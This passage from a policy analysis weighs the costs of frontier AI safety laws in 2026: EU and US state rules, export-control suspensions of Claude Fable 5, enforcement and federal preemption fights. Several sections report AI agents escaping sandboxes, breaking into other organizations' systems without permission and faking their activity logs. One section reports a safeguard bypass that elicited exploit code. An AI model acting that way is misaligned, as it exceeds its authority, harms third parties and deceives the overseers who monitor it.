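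In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its coming multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, in the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. Axios reported at the time that Meta's problem was with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, not the AI Act. Meta wanted to train on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts, and in June the Irish data protection regulator had asked it to pause that plan. Meta still intended to launch in the United Kingdom, which has nearly the same privacy law, because it was less uncertain about how regulators there would apply it.

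Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 under terms that do not license it to individuals living in the EU or companies based there. Europeans may still use products that other companies build with the model. Meta gave no reason in the terms, but it had placed the same restriction on its multimodal models in September 2024. The AI Act is unlikely to have been the immediate cause, because its duties for general-purpose models would not begin for another four months, and models already on the market by then had until August 2027 to comply. Concern about privacy law fits the history better, though Meta may also have been thinking about the AI Act.

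Meta came closest to blaming the AI Act in July 2025, when Joel Kaplan predicted that the Code would hold back the release of frontier models in Europe, but he did not name a model that Meta had delayed because of it.

### From proposed clearance to a voluntary review

The US federal government delayed or interrupted two major releases in 2026 without using a frontier safety law. The federal debate grew out of Mythos, an Anthropic model with powerful hacking abilities. In April, Anthropic chose to share it with selected partners rather than the public, according to The Information.

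In early May, the Trump administration was reportedly considering a rule requiring government clearance before certain frontier models could be released. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, compared the idea to a Food and Drug Administration review, according to National Law Review. President Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but postponed the signing because he disliked "certain aspects". He had reportedly heard from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

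The postponed draft did not make clearance mandatory either. Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order* compared the texts and found that both described a voluntary framework and ruled out compulsory licensing. The main change to the review was cutting it from a maximum of 90 days to 30.

Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking abilities to decide which are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", and the public may wait longer. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider whether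 their release timelines should allow for the review.

Officials finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished in September. A smaller developer could not know whether to plan for a month of review.

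The White House did not return to compulsory vetting that autumn. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with no waiting period before a release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) summarizes its terms as internal controls, a team to check them, outside audits and board oversight. In December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If they do, the baseline will already include some of the cost of the audits that Illinois requires from 2028.

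### Why Claude Fable 5 disappeared for 18 days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defense.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access to either model without a license. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

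Lutnick relied on export control law, which restricts the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. He wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

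Anthropic called this a minor bypass. It tested older and weaker models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and every one could produce the same exploit demonstration. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to all frontier developers would essentially halt their new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the finding, but it named the models it had tested, so others could check its claim.

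The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Selected US organizations had regained access to Mythos 5 a few days earlier, after a 26 June letter described in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026). In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the restrictions, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

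Anthropic lost more than 18 days of sales. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks suspicious requests, to stop the technique described in the Amazon report. It acknowledged that the classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding, which is a loss of performance in Leike's sense. The company also promised technical staff and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing. A government imposed all of these safety costs, but not through the state laws or the AI Act.

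Pre-release testing had not prevented the dispute. In the weeks before launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organizations had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic wanted officials to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in a statute. The June order came from one department, and Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that no interagency review had taken place or was required (S&P Global, 2026). A statute with a clear standard could also have delayed Fable 5, but Anthropic would have known the standard before launch.

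### The staggered launch of GPT-5.6

Later in June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reported that around 20 organizations got access. OpenAI suggested organizations and the government gave feedback.

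OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July, two weeks after Axios reported the request. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official denied giving OpenAI a "green light", saying the company did not need permission. OpenAI complied with the request anyway, although it said a staggered release was not its preferred approach. Anthropic had just lost two models to an order that took effect immediately, which may have made a voluntary request hard to refuse.

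The request may have delayed OpenAI's full launch only slightly. When the limited release began, the company was planning two more weeks of security testing by people before the full launch, according to Fortune (2026). If OpenAI would have finished those tests first anyway, most of the two-week wait would have happened without the request. But the government did take away the company's choice of who could use the model in the meantime.

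### Delays that developers chose

OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped some work on their own initiative in 2026, after their models broke into other organizations' systems. In August, OpenAI put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release and delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and halted outside cyber evaluations, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

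After another incident on 20 September, OpenAI announced a wider pause in training its most capable models. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do, according to a September 2026 Reuters report citing the Wall Street Journal.

| What stopped | For how long | Who decided | Source |
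|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 18 days | Commerce Department | Anthropic |
| Broad access to GPT-5.6 | About two weeks | OpenAI, at the White House's request | Axios |
| OpenAI's training for deployment | Two weeks | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned October release shelved | OpenAI | Reuters |

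A training pause delays a release by less than the length of the pause, because the company can work on other parts of the model in the meantime. But these pauses lasted about two or four weeks, and the Code recommends four weeks of testing. Companies that chose to pause for that long can evidently tolerate a similar delay when they think the risk justifies it, though they would be less willing to tolerate one for a test they thought useless.

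The companies gave safety reasons for stopping, but they may also have had legal ones. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the Code, which bars signatories from continuing to develop a model whose risks they find unacceptable, and the AI Office had gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. SB 53 required both companies to follow their published frameworks. The Federal Trade Commission also opened an investigation into several leading AI companies over possibly unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The companies may not have known about the investigation when they first stopped work.

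The frontier laws probably explain little of the pauses. A company whose agents have broken into someone else's computers could already face lawsuits, a criminal investigation and the loss of customers, whether or not it has a published framework. Anthropic also faced Lutnick's threat to reimpose controls. Legal exposure may have affected how long the companies waited, but their public explanations do not show how much.

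## Enforcement so far and the price of a violation

By early December 2026, no regulator had announced a fine against a developer under any of the frontier laws. The European Commission had sent formal questions to AI companies, and California had sued OpenAI, apparently under older laws that apply to every business. So far, enforcement has taken up developers' staff time and left them with legal fees and the risk of a later penalty.

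### Who can punish what

The Commission enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), it can also demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order the provider to correct a breach or reduce a risk. In serious cases it can restrict a model's availability in the EU (Mondaq).

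The attorneys general of California and New York seek the main penalties in their states. California's can ask for up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The maximum under New York's RAISE Act will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act gives private parties no right to sue, according to National Law Review. New York's Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, six weeks before the act's safety duties begin. Illinois's duties also start in January 2027, so neither state could punish a breach of these duties in 2026.

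The gap between European and state fines is widest for the largest companies. For a developer with €40 billion in turnover, a European fine of 3 percent would be €1.2 billion. California would have to prove more than a thousand violations, and win the maximum penalty for each, to reach that sum.

| | European Union | California | New York, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum for a company with €40 billion in turnover | €1.2 billion | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
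| Maximum for an independent startup with €50 million in turnover | €15 million | None under SB 53 | None from the Attorney General |
| Source | WSGR Data Advisor | O’Melveny | National Law Review |

The €15 million maximum applies to any company with less than €500 million in turnover. For the startup in the table, that is 30 percent of annual turnover. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of a breach, so it would be unlikely to fine a startup that much for a late document.

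Article 101 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, limits fines to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, figures Mondaq also gives. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. It gives a lower maximum of 1 percent or €7.5 million for ignoring a request for information about a model. The EU can fine companies a larger share of turnover under its privacy law (4 percent) and its Digital Services Act for online platforms (6 percent).

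### The EU's requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August 2026. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on 26 August that companies had already received them. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, posted about the requests on LinkedIn the following weekend, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), which probably explains the later date.

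The requests went to two groups. Developers of some of the most advanced models received questions about safety and security. Companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor joined the AI Office's informal talks on compliance had to explain how they followed copyright law and provide the missing summaries. Mondaq counts more than 30 companies in the copyright group alone, while Boursorama and Borak give that number for all the requests.

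Only the safety questions are relevant to the cost of frontier safety rules. They covered how a company protects its models from theft and tampering, which outside experts had tested them, and how it monitors them after release. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, adds that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

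The letters required a reply even though they were titled "Simple request for information". As Mondaq reads the rules, a company may ignore a simple request about certain AI systems, but a model provider that ignores a request risks a fine. Each request to a model provider must state its legal basis and purpose, list the information required, set a deadline and warn of the possible fines. An incomplete or misleading answer can also lead to a fine, so lawyers have to check what the security and research teams write.

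A signatory of the Code of Practice should already have most of the documents. If ten people still needed four weeks to collect and check them, at the $500,000 per person per year used in the earlier staffing example, the reply would cost about $385,000, plus any outside lawyers. A company that refused to sign the Code would probably spend more on defending its own methods. If the AI Office finds the answers insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself, which would take up more of the developer's time.

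In October the Commission named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of its information requests, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* called the requests an investigation, but Virkkunen described them as a first step that could lead to one.

On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies more questions while it was still analyzing their first answers. It asked how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Uuk adds that officials wanted to know how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. No formal proceeding or fine had followed by early December.

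### The first complaint under SB 53

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 in February 2026, less than six weeks after the law took effect. The complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI had released on 5 February. In its system card for the model, OpenAI wrote that it was treating the launch as "High" risk for cybersecurity, the first time it had done so. The Midas Project alleged that the company had not followed its own published safety framework. OpenAI replied that it believed it was complying with the law.

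The two sides also disagreed about what the framework required. The Midas Project argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before it released the model, according to Fortune (2026). Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. But a vaguely written framework is harder to enforce, because to win a penalty, the Attorney General must show what the company promised.

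The Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but, according to Fortune, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public action under SB 53 followed. The office may have found no violation, may still be investigating, or may never have opened a case.

In August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that had amended the bill, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law (Mission Local, 2026).

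### Whether the 2026 incidents had to be reported

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were testing got into other organizations' computer systems without permission. Lawmakers wrote the reporting duties partly for cases in which a developer loses control of a model, so these incidents are a fair test of those duties.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, and two of those require death or injury. A developer therefore does not always have to tell the state when it loses control of a model and the model breaks into another company.

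The fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, is less clear-cut. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law excludes the type of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. But the statute excludes only evaluations designed to provoke deception of the developer, and OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. A prosecutor could argue that this was deception outside the exclusion, but would then have to show that it revealed a materially greater risk of mass casualties or at least a billion dollars in damage. Snow's conclusion is therefore defensible, though a court might disagree.

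Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover the later disclosures by Anthropic and Meta either. New York copied California's definition, so a similar attack in 2027 would probably not trigger its shorter, 72-hour reporting deadline.

Senator Wiener told Mission Local that he believed the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He is probably right if the models met the bill's size and cost thresholds, because it would have required developers to report serious failures of their controls even if nobody was hurt. Fortune (2026) reported that in August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California to strengthen SB 53.

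The European rules worked better. The Code of Practice requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before announcing them, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were behind the Hugging Face attack. It announced this the next day, so it met the deadline if the five days are counted from that discovery.

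Other incidents are harder to judge. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents had hijacked a German website. It is not public whether OpenAI had told the Commission, or when the company found out. Virkkunen said officials had learned of some incidents from the press and that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

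The Code's deadline has a weakness, because a developer that monitors its agents poorly can learn of an incident months late and still report it on time. Such a developer may have breached the separate duties to assess and reduce risk, but the Commission would need to examine its internal systems to prove that.

Some lawyers also doubt that the AI Act applies to a model still in testing, since its duties concern models on the market. Punto Informatico reported that a Commission official told reporters the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The lawyers' objection matters less for the Hugging Face attack, because one of the models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 broadly days earlier. But if a court accepted their reading, developers' reports about unreleased models would be largely voluntary. The July attack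 also came before the Commission gained the power to fine, which gives OpenAI another possible defense.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September. At the end of that month, he subpoenaed OpenAI about its security incidents more broadly, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

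California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims of public nuisance and violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bars illegal, unfair and fraudulent business practices, but none under SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised the public strict controls on its tests while it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. His office counts at least 80 incidents. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes that no court has tested the allegations.

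OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. Bonta disputes that last claim, writing in the complaint that OpenAI had answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages.

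Bonta is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If the court counted each of the 80 incidents once, the total would be $200,000, a fifth of the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total could be far higher if the court counted every customer OpenAI had misled. He also wants a judge to order better monitoring and secure testing environments, and to make the company give up profits from the practices he calls risky. These requests probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

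Most of the cost of defending this case counts as baseline, because Bonta could have brought the same claims without SB 53. Other officials have also acted without a frontier law. Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI on 24 August, and Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reported that attorneys general from 15 states, led by Iowa's, were seeking information about the attack.

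SB 53 could still add to OpenAI's liability. Its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk overlaps with Bonta's claim that the company's safety promises were deceptive. He would have to connect those promises to catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could answer that they were reasonable and made in good faith. The Unfair Competition Law also covers false promises about ordinary security, which may have made it the easier choice.

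### How far likely penalties can change conduct

A company deciding whether to obey a rule has reason to consider the expected penalty, which is the likely fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. The maximum fine matters only if regulators might impose it.

A recent Commission fine under another law suggests a much lower figure. By July 2026, according to Soares, the Commission had announced an €890 million fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition rules for large platforms. Lawfare's figure for Alphabet implies a turnover above €300 billion, so the fine was less than 0.3 percent of that. The same proportion for the AI developer with €40 billion in turnover would be about €120 million, a tenth of the maximum. One fine under a different law is weak evidence, but it is a more realistic guide than the 3 percent maximum.

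The table compares these penalties with the earlier example of a company with $47 billion in revenue, which loses about $6 million for each day a new model is late.

| Penalty | Amount | Equivalent delay to the new model |
|---|---|---|
| California, one violation at the maximum | $1 million | About 4 hours |
| New York, one repeat violation at the maximum | $3 million | About 11 hours |
| EU, in proportion to Google's fine | About $140 million | About 22 days |
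| EU, at the maximum | $1.4 billion | About 7 months |

Suppose the company can release the model four weeks early, and earn about $180 million, by skipping a test it has promised to run. A California fine would hardly affect the decision to skip the test. A European fine in proportion to Google's would not offset the gain, even if the company were certain to pay it. The maximum European fine would offset the gain if the company thought it had at least a 13 percent chance of paying it.

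The state penalties can get companies to publish frameworks and file reports on time, which is most of what SB 53 requires. If a required report costs $100,000 to prepare, writing it is cheaper than risking a $1 million fine when the chance of being fined is above 10 percent. But the penalties are much too small to make a company keep an expensive promise in its framework if money is its only concern.

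The chance of a penalty depends on whether officials learn of a violation. Soares reported that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, and that the 38 extra posts the Commission had proposed still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Companies that build products on a model can file a complaint against its developer, and the AI Office has opened a tool for such complaints. California must accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public as well as from developers. But usually only an employee would notice a skipped internal test.

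US political pressure may also make a large European fine less likely. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies over the Google fine and warned that it would pay "a very big price". The Commission went ahead with that fine, but a case against OpenAI or Anthropic would be its first under the AI Act and would raise untested legal questions about models in development.

The Commission can also restrict a model, which could cost a developer more than a fine. If the EU accounted for a fifth of the €40 billion developer's sales (a hypothetical share), losing those sales would cost about €670 million a month. A restriction would also cut off European businesses that rely on the model, so the Commission would probably order the company to fix the problem first.

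## State-by-state rules and the federal attempts to override them

A developer sells the same model in every state and in Europe, so it has to comply with the rules of every government that regulates the model. Each law adds its own filings, legal work and legal risk. Companies have complained about this since 2024, when OpenAI warned of a "patchwork of state laws". If two laws conflict, a company has to build two versions of its product or leave one market.

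In *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), Americans for Prosperity and its allies asked Congress to preempt some state AI laws temporarily while it wrote a lasting national framework, arguing that fragmented rules threatened national security. Large technology companies were lobbying harder for a single federal standard that spring, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom warned that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits, because the states' laws differ.

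The argument for overriding state laws is strongest when those laws contradict one another. Only three states have frontier safety laws, and two of them copied much of the third state's law.

### Where the frontier laws differ

| Duty | Where the rules differ | What a company can reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | New York requires more detail than California. The EU's Code of Practice also requires state-of-the-art methods | One public framework with New York's level of detail, and a longer confidential version for the AI Office |
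| Report on each new model | The states require public summaries, which must be machine-readable in Illinois. The AI Office receives full test results | One system card for the three states, drawn from the EU report |
| Incident reports | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois, 2 to 15 days in the EU | One on-call team and most of the same text |
| Risk from internal use | Regular summaries in all three states | Much the same summary |
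| Outside checks | Yearly compliance audit in Illinois from 2028, and independent model tests under the Code | The same records, but two separate reviews |
| Registration | Every two years in New York, every year in Illinois | Nearly the same information |
| Payments to the regulator | New York and Illinois | Nothing |

These duties don't conflict, so a company can comply everywhere by meeting the strictest version of each. CSIS found that governments largely agree on how to govern a frontier model but disagree on which models and risks to cover. Most of the disagreement is between Europe and the United States. A company that tests for harmful manipulation because the Code requires it would still have to run those tests if Congress abolished every state law.

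Using one framework everywhere creates a legal risk, because California could also penalize a company for failing to follow details it wrote to satisfy New York. A shorter framework for California would avoid this, but the company would have to keep the two documents consistent, and employees and reporters would notice any difference between them.

The patchwork argument is more persuasive about the future. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten more states copy New York. Complying with each new law takes half the time of an employee who costs $500,000 a year, as in earlier examples, and each state charges the company $1 million for its regulator's costs. The company would pay $12.5 million a year, including $10 million in fees. That is 2.5 percent of revenue at the $500 million threshold and about 0.03 percent at $47 billion. A single regulator would reduce the fees, but making the state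 laws identical would not.

Bills in other states suggest that new laws will not all copy existing ones. According to CSIS, Massachusetts's S. 2630 has the same revenue threshold and reporting deadlines as California's law. Michigan's H.B. 4668 would cover a developer that spent more than $5 million on computing for one model and more than $100 million on all its models over 12 months. It would require outside audits but let developers decide whether and how to report incidents. If it passed as written, some companies with no duties under other states' frontier AI laws would have to hire auditors.

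### What CCIA's $600 billion measures

The best-known estimate of what a patchwork of state laws costs came from CCIA, the trade group that had opposed SB 1047 and SB 53. It lobbies for companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. In CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, calculated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 through 2035. The figure is a gain to the federal budget and does not include what developers pay to comply.

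- **$39 billion in cheaper contracts.** The government would spend about $1.3 trillion on professional services over the decade. Wagener took a 15 percent productivity gain for workers who use AI, from CCIA's own research, and assumed that uniform rules would raise AI use at these contractors by 20 percent. Multiplying the two gives 3 percent, and 3 percent of $1.3 trillion is $39 billion.
- **$561 billion in extra taxes.** The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, expects AI to raise American output by 1.5 percent by 2035, or about $660 billion in that year. Wagener assumed that the government would collect 17.3 percent of the extra output each year and added up the ten years.

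The second amount, which makes up more than nine-tenths of the total, wrongly credits preemption with all the growth that Penn Wharton expects from AI, as if state laws would otherwise prevent all of it. Wagener labeled the whole forecast gain "GDP With Federal Preemption" and compared it with a baseline that left the gain out. If preemption were responsible for a tenth of that growth, the extra taxes would come to $56 billion.

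Wagener's estimate more than doubled in six months, mainly because he chose a different growth forecast, not because he had learned more about the cost of state laws. CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), published that May, put the saving at up to $269 billion. The procurement figure was higher than in November, at $65 billion, because he assumed a 25 percent productivity gain. The tax figure was $204 billion, because he assumed AI would add $1.2 trillion to output over ten years. The November forecast implies about $3.2 trillion.

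Very little of the estimate concerns frontier safety. Wagener counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, on all subjects. His list dated from July 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53 and Hochul signed the RAISE Act, so the 131 probably include neither. He described contractors who need different versions of an AI tool in different states, but the frontier laws put duties on model developers, not contractors, and don't require a model to behave differently from state to state.

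Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, similarly tried to extrapolate the nationwide cost of such rules from a study that predicted Colorado's AI law would cost the state 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output. That law dealt with algorithmic discrimination, meaning unfair treatment by automated systems, and Colorado replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect.

Counting duplicated filings, fees and audits is a better way to work out what overlapping frontier laws cost than using either estimate, since neither measures that cost. For three states, the duplication likely costs a large developer a few million dollars a year.

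### Two attempts to ban state laws

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to block state AI regulation without setting any federal rules. They first proposed a 10-year moratorium in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and spending package. According to the Center for American Progress (2025), a think tank that opposed the moratorium, Senator Ted Cruz tied it to federal broadband funding after the Senate parliamentarian raised concerns. The bill added $500 million to the broadband program, but the Center thought the condition could affect the full $42.5 billion, so a state that kept its AI laws might have lost far more than its share of the new money.

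Supporters then weakened the moratorium by exempting laws that apply to everyone and cutting its length from ten years to five, according to the Institute for Law & AI. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

No state imposed frontier safety duties on developers at the time, so the moratorium would not have cut anyone's current costs. It would have blocked SB 53 and the RAISE Act for at least five years, or made California and New York choose between those laws and broadband money. It required nothing of developers in return, and the institute wrote that the moratorium would have replaced targeted state regulation "with nothing".

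The second attempt came that November. President Trump called on House Republicans to put a ban in the annual defense bill "or pass a separate Bill", and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said they would consider it, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and Cruz supported a moratorium, S&P Global reported. CCIA published its $600 billion estimate ten days after Trump's post, while lawmakers were still considering the idea. The attempt also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). SB 53 was already law but not yet in force, so a broad ban might have canceled its duties weeks before they began.

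### Pressure from the White House and the courts

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Attorney General to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving broadband program money not used for building networks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

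The order applies to federal agencies and puts pressure on states. It imposes no new duties on developers and cannot repeal a state law, so companies still had to comply with SB 53 when its requirements began three weeks later. New York and Illinois went ahead with their own laws in 2026 despite the threat to their funding. By the end of November, the task force had not won a court ruling against a state AI law.

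Informal pressure may have worked better in Utah. Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, had proposed a law for developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for those earning at least $500 million a year. It would have required them to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days, and would have let whistleblowers sue them. In February 2026, a White House office sent a Utah Senate leader a letter calling the bill "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). If the letter was the reason it died, developers avoided a fourth set of state filings because of it.

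In March 2026, the White House sent Congress a framework of recommendations for a "minimally burdensome national standard". According to CSIS, the aim was a national law that would preempt existing and future state AI laws. The framework itself did not change any legal duties. In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no authority to do this.

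xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, went to court itself. It sued California over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It also challenged Colorado's AI law, as did the Justice Department, but the state rewrote that law before any court ruled.

Neither is a frontier safety law. Even if xAI's suit overturned AB 2013 entirely, SB 53 would still require frameworks and incident reports. The suit is consistent with xAI's choice to sign only the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice.

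### The Great American AI Act

The 2026 proposals in the House were different because they offered companies a single national rule in exchange for new federal duties. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, but left them free to regulate how people use AI.

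The draft's main duties applied to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It would have required them to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, as in California. They would also have had to hire licensed independent auditors every six months and would have faced fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Under the definitions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the auditors would have judged both whether a company's framework was adequate and whether the company followed it. The Illinois audit checks only compliance with the framework.

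Under the invented staffing figures used earlier, an Illinois audit would cost $216,000 to $1.9 million. Two such audits a year would cost about $430,000 to $3.8 million, before any extra charge for judging adequacy. Most large developers would therefore have paid more under this draft than under the state laws it would have displaced.

Trahan's office said the draft bill would "federalize" the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. Tech Times reported that critics objected that this was hard to distinguish from abolishing them. The office said the draft would also override AB 2013 and parts of California's watermarking law.

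Hendrix (2026) reported in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. Labor and consumer groups objected to the preemption. Axios reported in *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies, so the administration's support for the draft was not assured, even though it had asked for preemption.

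### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption after seven weeks of feedback, according to Capitol Releases, and introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticized the June draft, supported the new bill. The table compares the state laws with the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| | State laws | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
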